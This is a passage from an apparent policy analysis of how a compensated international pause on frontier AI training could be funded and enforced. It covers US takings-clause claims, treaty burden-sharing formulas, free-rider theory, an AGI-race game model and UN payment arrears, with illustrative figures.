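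Most losses from a pause would probably fail these tests. A data centre that can no longer train frontier models can still run existing ones, so it keeps some value. Profits from models that have not been built barely count as property. Developers would also struggle to show that they never expected regulation, since their chief executives had warned of catastrophe and called for a slower pace.

A company would have a stronger case for compensation if it could never release a nearly finished model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) warns that if the government restricts a model's release, it may have to compensate developers for what they have already spent on it. Musser notes that the government can sometimes take property in an emergency without paying. That defence might cover the first months of a pause, but a court could find it less convincing after twenty years.

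Compensation for trade secrets might be the largest expense. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets are private property under the Takings Clause, and Musser explains that AI companies depend on them heavily because copyright and patents protect so little of their work. A secret loses its legal protection once it is public. International inspectors could expose training methods by accident, and a government could disclose them deliberately by sharing them with other states. Technology sharing, which looks cheap in Stafford and Trager's model, could therefore lead to large court awards.

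Musser's main practical advice is to include a way to claim compensation in the American law that puts a pause into effect. A federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on disclosing tobacco formulas that gave companies no way to get paid. The Supreme Court accepted a pesticide law that sent compensation disputes to arbitration first. If the pause law did the same, a dispute over one secret would be less likely to bring down the whole law.

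An award would move money from American taxpayers to the companies' shareholders, so it would change the government's budget but not the country's total loss. If courts awarded developers $10 billion a year, the Treasury would still have a net gain of $38 billion under the UN scale with full compensation. It would have a net loss of $10 billion with the offset, and $16.6 billion if the United States could not claim at all.

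Other states would have good reason to keep compensation awarded under US law out of the fund's calculations. French taxpayers should not pay more because a US court took a generous view of property rights, or because Congress promised developers by law more than the Constitution requires. The fund should measure losses by one standard for every country. If it paid companies directly, US law should deduct those payments from what the companies could claim at home, or owners would be compensated twice for the same abandoned data centre.

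## Which rule would states join and keep paying under?

Nobody can force a sovereign state to sign an agreement or to stay in one, so a burden-sharing rule has to leave each member at least as well off inside as outside. As an inequality, this participation condition is

W − ℓ + (c − sF) ≥ O

Here W is what the added safety is worth to the state, ℓ is the value of the AI benefits it gives up, c − sF is its net position, and O is what it would get by staying out.

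O depends on how other states react. If the pause collapses without the state, O is zero because every state returns to its original position. If the others pause anyway, O can be large because the state gets much of the safety without accepting the restrictions or paying compensation.

### A deal that one side refuses

Suppose the only parties are the United States, China and all other states acting as one. As assumed earlier, under the pause they lose $70 billion, $15 billion and $15 billion a year respectively. Suppose also that the safety it provides is worth $60 billion a year to the United States, $40 billion to China and $50 billion to the others. These three values are invented. Together the parties gain safety worth $150 billion a year and lose $100 billion, for a net gain of $50 billion. For now, assume that the pause collapses if any party refuses.

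| Fund | United States, gain ($bn) | China, gain ($bn) | Others, gain ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | +25 | +35 |
| Full compensation, paid by compute share | −12 | +30 | +32 |
| Full compensation, paid by UN scale | +38 | +20 | −8 |
| Half compensation, paid by UN scale | +14 | +22.5 | +13.5 |

Every row adds up to $50 billion, but only the rule in the last row gives all three parties a reason to sign. Without a fund, the United States would refuse. A compute charge would leave it slightly worse off, and a bigger fund would not help, because the United States would pay 72 per cent of the money and receive 70 per cent of it. Under the UN scale, the United States would sign but the other states would not, because they would have to pay a net $43 billion and have only $35 billion to spare.

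Repaying half of each loss solves the problem, as would any fraction between about 21 and 81 per cent. Repaying more than that would not, so a more generous fund is not always more attractive.

### Why treaties struggle to keep their members

The economist Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that dividing the burden is easier than keeping countries from leaving. If cooperation produces a total gain, some set of payments will make every country better off than it would be with no agreement. But no court or police force can enforce a treaty, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that members stay because they would be worse off if they left.

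A standard textbook example shows why that is difficult. Ten identical countries can each clean up their pollution at a cost of 2.5, and each clean-up is worth 1 to every country. If all ten do it, each gains 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. But a country that leaves while the others carry on gets 9, so countries keep leaving until three remain. Those three gain only 0.5 each, but they stay because if one left, the other two would be paying 2.5 each for a benefit of 2 and would stop too. The treaty delivers 30 per cent of the possible gain.

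| Cost of each clean-up | Countries that stay | Possible total gain | Gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 85 | 17 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 75 | 22.5 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 15 | 13.5 |

The treaty keeps the most members when there is least to gain. Barrett similarly concludes that, more generally, cooperation is often hardest when it would be most valuable, because deterring free riders then takes penalties so severe that members would hurt themselves by imposing them. In the two models in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994), treaties achieve little more than no cooperation would when many countries share a resource.

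Barrett doubts that money changes this, because a promise to pay also needs enforcing. Payments alone therefore have almost no effect on how much cooperation a treaty can sustain. Under the Montreal Protocol, he argues, rich countries had an incentive to cut their own ozone-depleting chemicals, and the difficulty became getting them to pay poor countries to do the same.

An AI pause differs from the textbook example, in which each polluter adds a little to the harm, because a single defector might build the dangerous system. Suppose the ten countries were safe only if all ten stopped. Each would then gain 7.5 by staying and nothing by leaving, so none would want to free-ride.

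The United States and China are roughly in this position, but Japan is not. If Japan stopped paying its $6.9 billion a year and the other payers covered the gap, it would be just as safe as before. The free-rider problem would therefore arise among the states that mostly contribute money.

### A transfer rule that could hold

Chander and Tulkens (1994), in *The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, are more optimistic. Their approach leads to a simple rule for countries that pollute one another. The countries pool the full cost of cutting pollution, repay each one for its own costs, and divide the total in proportion to how much each suffers from an extra unit of pollution. Translated to a pause, with L for the world's total loss, the rule is roughly

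net position = ℓ − (W ÷ the sum of every state's W) × L

This rule combines full compensation with Lindahl's shares. In the three-party example, the United States would pay 40 per cent of the fund, China 26.7 per cent and the others 33.3 per cent. After compensation, they would gain $20 billion, $13.3 billion and $16.7 billion respectively, which is a third of what the safety is worth to each. The rule depends on governments reporting honestly how much they value the safety, and they have good reason not to.

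Chander and Tulkens prove that, under their assumptions, no group of countries could do better by leaving and making its own arrangements. The crucial assumption is that if a group leaves, the remaining countries stop cooperating and each acts in its own interest.

That assumption matters a great deal in the example. Suppose the other states have no frontier developers and refuse to join. The United States and China could still pause together, gaining $100 billion of safety for $85 billion of losses, if China paid the United States at least $10 billion. The other states would get their $50 billion of safety without contributing, but would still lose about $15 billion because Taiwan, for example, would sell fewer servers whether or not it signed. They would be $35 billion better off, compared with $16.7 billion inside the agreement, so they would join only if they believed that the two AI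 powers would otherwise resume racing.

Barrett thinks economists who make such assumptions define away the free-rider problem, because the threat to stop cooperating if one country leaves may not be credible. Countries that still gain from cooperating have little reason to stop just to punish the one that left. Chander (2003), in *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation*, defends the result by assuming that groups can freely merge or split and that they consider the final outcome instead of the immediate gain.

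For an AI pause, each side is right about different countries. If the United States resumed frontier training, China would have strong reason to follow, so there would be a real threat of the pause collapsing. But neither the United States nor China would restart a race it considered dangerous just to punish Germany for not paying.

Chander and Tulkens also assume that the harm to each country depends on everyone's combined emissions, which fits AI badly because one reckless developer could cause the whole catastrophe. This risk makes the AI powers less likely to leave the agreement and free-ride, but it also strengthens their bargaining position, because a state whose refusal would destroy the entire $50 billion gain can demand nearly all of it.

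The agreement could also make staying out more expensive. In the example, the other states would join if exclusion cost them more than $18.3 billion a year. MIRI's drafts would deny AI chips to non-members. Barrett explains that the Montreal Protocol's trade sanctions were credible mainly because members feared that production would otherwise move to non-members. AI developers could likewise move their training to data centres in non-member countries, so members would have their own reasons to cut off chips. Sanctions would work less well on Japan and the Netherlands, which help to make the chips and could retaliate.

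Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. For climate change, he recommends separate but linked agreements for individual gases. States could similarly put a pause's training limits in one agreement and the fund in another, so that a dispute over money did not automatically release the AI powers from the training limits. But a state that stopped only because it expected payment would want the two agreements tightly linked.

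### The temptation to win the race

The AI powers have a reason to cheat that polluters lack, because the winner of the race might gain a lasting advantage. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) analyse this temptation for the research organisation RAND in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

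In the model, two equal countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI receives A and the second receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, below one half, of getting there first. If either accelerates, both bear a cost d from the added risk of catastrophe. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by

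(0.5 − x)(A − B)

If this is larger than d, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. If it is smaller than d, mutual restraint becomes stable, but mutual racing remains stable too, because a country gains nothing by holding back while its rival races.

Suppose winning is worth 100 more than losing and the slower country has a 20 per cent chance of winning. Accelerating alone is then worth 0.3 × 100 = 30. Both countries race if the harm to each from the shared danger is 20, but both can hold back if it is 40.

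The model has no payments between countries, but they are easy to add. If each country received y only while both held back, restraint would be stable when d + y exceeded 30. With a danger of 20, a payment above 10 would be enough. With a danger of 40, restraint is stable without payments, and the countries' main problem is to convince each other that they are not cheating. Wagman (2026) addresses this problem in practical terms in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences severe enough that countries do better by complying.

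In a version with many rounds, AGI may arrive in any of them, and countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. A yearly payment adds to the returns from restraint. If those returns are otherwise the same at either pace, the payment each round has to exceed

(chance of AGI this round ÷ chance of no AGI) × (30 − d)

With d at 20, a 10 per cent chance of AGI requires a payment of about 1.1 each round, a 50 per cent chance 10, and an 80 per cent chance 40. Compensation is therefore much cheaper while the breakthrough is still far away. If AI has already begun to speed up its own development, as Amodei believes, delay could make a compensated pause unaffordable.

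These numbers show only the direction of the effect. In the model, someone always builds AGI eventually, which a pause is meant to prevent. The model also assumes that the two countries are identical and agree about the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that unequal countries or different views of the risk could change the strategies.

### Who pays the UN, and who does not

States that join an agreement do not always pay their dues. In September 2026 the United States paid $725 million towards the UN's regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping, according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026). It still owed $4.26 billion at the end of that month, including $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026).

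No other state owes the regular budget a comparable amount. The human rights organisation ISHR lists the three largest debts and compares them with each state's 2025 dues.

| State | Unpaid regular-budget dues | As a percentage of 2025 dues |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $1.5 billion | 181% |
| Venezuela | $38 million | 1,652% |
| Mexico | $20 million | 51% |

The American figure has since fallen to $1.31 billion. China and Russia also owe considerable sums once peacekeeping is included (casquebleu, *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*). Most governments pay, though often late. By 1 October, 143 of the 193 members had paid their 2026 regular-budget dues in full (United Nations, 2026).

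The main penalty for not paying, under Article 19 of the UN Charter, is that a state loses its vote in the General Assembly if its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Venezuela had lost its vote by January 2026. The Assembly can let a state keep its vote if it cannot pay because of circumstances beyond its control, and in 2024 the Committee on Contributions recommended this for Comoros, São Tomé and Príncipe and Somalia.

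At 2026 rates, two years of American dues for the regular budget and peacekeeping come to about $4.2 billion, close to what the country owes. The test for losing the vote leaves out bills from the current year, so the United States may be further from the limit than it appears. Losing the vote would not affect its seat or veto in the Security Council.

The same penalty, loss of a vote, would come far too late for a compensation fund. China could owe $40 billion before it lost its vote, and Japan almost $14 billion. By then, a state that had paused in return for the money might have resumed training.

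Until this year, the UN also had a rule that made shortfalls worse. It had to credit unspent money against members' next bills, even if the money was unspent only because a member had never paid it. If China withheld its $20 billion from a compensation fund with this rule, the fund would pay out only $80 billion. It would then have to cut the next year's bills by the unspent $20 billion, although it had never received that money and claims were still outstanding.

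In June 2026 the General Assembly ended the practice of making the UN repay money it had never received. *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (Global Issues, 2026) calls the old practice "Kafkaesque". The Indian news site Onmanorama reports that, for a four-year trial, the UN will return unspent funds only when it has the cash. A compensation fund should adopt the new rule from the start.

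### Assessed contributions and voluntary ones

If a state can ignore its assessed contributions for years, they start to look voluntary. casquebleu accuses the United States of taking an "à la carte" approach, paying for the parts of the UN that interest it. A 1994 law also caps American payments for peacekeeping at 25 per cent of the total, but the UN charges 26.15 per cent, and Legis1 reports that this gap has driven the growth of the peacekeeping debt. If Congress applied the same cap to the illustrative fund, the United States could still pay its full bill under the UN scale, but $47 billion a year would go unpaid under a compute charge.

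Assessment still makes a difference because a state that misses an assessed payment owes a debt. Other members can raise that debt at every meeting, and a later government may settle it. Ecuador had no such claim on states that gave nothing to its Yasuní appeal, because contributions were voluntary.

Voluntary funding works better when donors bargain together. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, holds a pledging round every four years, in which each donor can see what the others are offering and adjust its own pledge. For 2022–2026 donors pledged about $5.3 billion, or $1.3 billion a year. But the illustrative fund needs about 75 times as much each year, and a government that disliked the pause could pledge nothing.

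A compensation fund could avoid some unpaid bills by subtracting what a state owes from what it is due. Under the UN scale with full compensation, the United States would be a net recipient on the assumed losses, so the fund would not need to collect from it. If the United States could not claim compensation, it would be a net payer, and its payment record would matter a great deal.

Subtraction uncomfortably moves the burden to the states that usually pay their bills, and their good record is for much smaller sums. Japan's share of the UN's $3.45 billion regular budget is about $240 million, and its full dues to the illustrative fund would be 29 times as large.

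A deposit would give the remaining payers a stronger reason to stay. Each could place a year's contribution with the fund in advance and lose it if it missed a payment or left the agreement. Barrett argues that a penalty strong enough to stop countries from leaving will also stop smaller violations, so one deposit could deter both. The penalty would also be credible, since the other members would lose nothing by keeping the money.

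Penalties for late payment do little if states can leave without consequence. In January 2026 President Trump told US agencies to stop taking part in or funding 66 international organisations, including 31 UN bodies, according to Legis1. The Montreal Protocol was better at keeping its members. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other parties implied that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett reports that the trade threat worked.

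### Formulas that mix several criteria

If income and compute each give one side a reason to refuse, a fund could base contributions on both. International bodies have used or proposed mixed formulas for decades.

**The International Monetary Fund (IMF)** assigns each member a quota, which determines how much it pays in, how much it can normally borrow and most of its votes. The quota formula weights GDP at 50 per cent, openness to trade and finance at 30 per cent, the variability of a country's international receipts and capital flows at 15 per cent, and official reserves at 5 per cent. The GDP figure blends GDP at market exchange rates (60 per cent) with GDP at purchasing-power parity (40 per cent). A final step slightly reduces the shares of the largest members.

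Yet the formula only guides negotiations. The United States has about 17.4 per cent of quotas, and China has about 6.4 per cent, less than half of what the formula would give it. Changing quotas takes 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States has more than 16 per cent, so it can block any change. In 2023 members approved a 50 per cent increase in quotas that left each member's share the same.

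China wants a larger IMF quota because it would bring more influence. In a compensation fund, a larger share would only mean a larger bill, so governments would argue for data and weights that reduce their shares. A fund could weaken this incentive by giving states that pay more a greater say in its spending, but the states receiving compensation would then depend on the goodwill of the states paying it.

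The GEF began with "basic shares" taken from an earlier round of contributions to the World Bank's fund for poor countries. These shares reflected past bargaining as well as income, and gave the United States about 21 per cent and Japan about 18 per cent. They were not binding, and in the 2022–2026 round the United States pledged roughly 11 per cent of the total. A table of shares can give negotiators a starting point for voluntary payments, but it can't make a reluctant donor pay its full share.

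Greenhouse Development Rights, a climate proposal that Paul Baer and colleagues published in 2008, comes closest to what a pause would need. It combines capacity to pay with responsibility for emissions since 1990, usually with equal weights. Capacity counts only income above $7,500 per person, adjusted for local prices, so the poor owe nothing wherever they live. If one person earns $5,000 and another $20,000, their combined capacity is $12,500. Using their average income would give only $10,000, because the poorer person's shortfall would offset part of the richer person's capacity.

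The proposal assigned 33 per cent of the global climate burden for 2010 to the United States, 5.5 per cent to China and 0.5 per cent to India. China's share would be much larger now, because far more of its people earn above the threshold.

A pause fund could replace past emissions with compute. If w is the weight on compute, a state's share is

s = w × (compute share) + (1 − w) × (UN share)

The table applies this to the illustrative fund. The last three columns use the earlier three-party example, with full compensation and the invented values for safety.

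| Weight on compute | US bill ($bn) | China's bill ($bn) | Others' bill ($bn) | US gain ($bn) | China's gain ($bn) | Others' gain ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22 | 20 | 58 | +38 | +20 | −8 |
| 25% | 34.5 | 17.5 | 48 | +25.5 | +22.5 | +2 |
| 50% | 47 | 15 | 38 | +13 | +25 | +12 |
| 75% | 59.5 | 12.5 | 28 | +0.5 | +27.5 | +22 |
| 100% | 72 | 10 | 18 | −12 | +30 | +32 |

Moving ten points of weight from income to compute adds $5 billion to the American bill and takes $1 billion off China's. All three parties would join at any weight between 20 and 76 per cent. Equal weights are well inside this range, and China's payment would then equal its assumed loss.

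A mixed formula can therefore satisfy the participation condition where either part alone would fail. But there is no principle for choosing a weight of 30 per cent over one of 60 per cent, at which the United States would pay $15 billion a year.

The compute half also couldn't begin until inspectors had a reliable count of chips. The fund could start with the UN scale and phase in compute over several years. Negotiators would have to write the phase-in into the original agreement, as with a levy on developers.

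### Why negotiators return to the UN scale

The UN has used the same method for every scale from 2001–2003 to 2025–2027, despite persistent complaints. Some members of the Committee on Contributions want income per head to count for more, but the UN report on the current scale notes that the General Assembly had given the Committee no recent guidance on changing the method. The Assembly takes most budget decisions by consensus, so the existing method continues when members cannot agree on a replacement.

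Negotiators elsewhere benefit from this deadlock. They can use a table that almost every government has already accepted for another purpose, with figures that finance ministries recognise. Otherwise they would have to argue over exchange rates, base years and discounts for poor countries, and each state would know what every choice would cost it. When everyone could accept many different divisions of a bill, one that is already in use stands out.

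It also leaves more time for more important questions. Barrett criticised the negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change for focusing on each country's emission limits and giving little thought to participation and enforcement. He thought they should first have asked what kind of agreement they could enforce. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada later withdrew.

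The UN scale's familiarity would matter less once the bills reached billions. In the three-party example, the states outside the two AI powers would not join under the UN scale with full compensation. They would join if the fund repaid only part of each loss, so negotiators could keep the UN scale and bargain only over the percentage of losses to repay.
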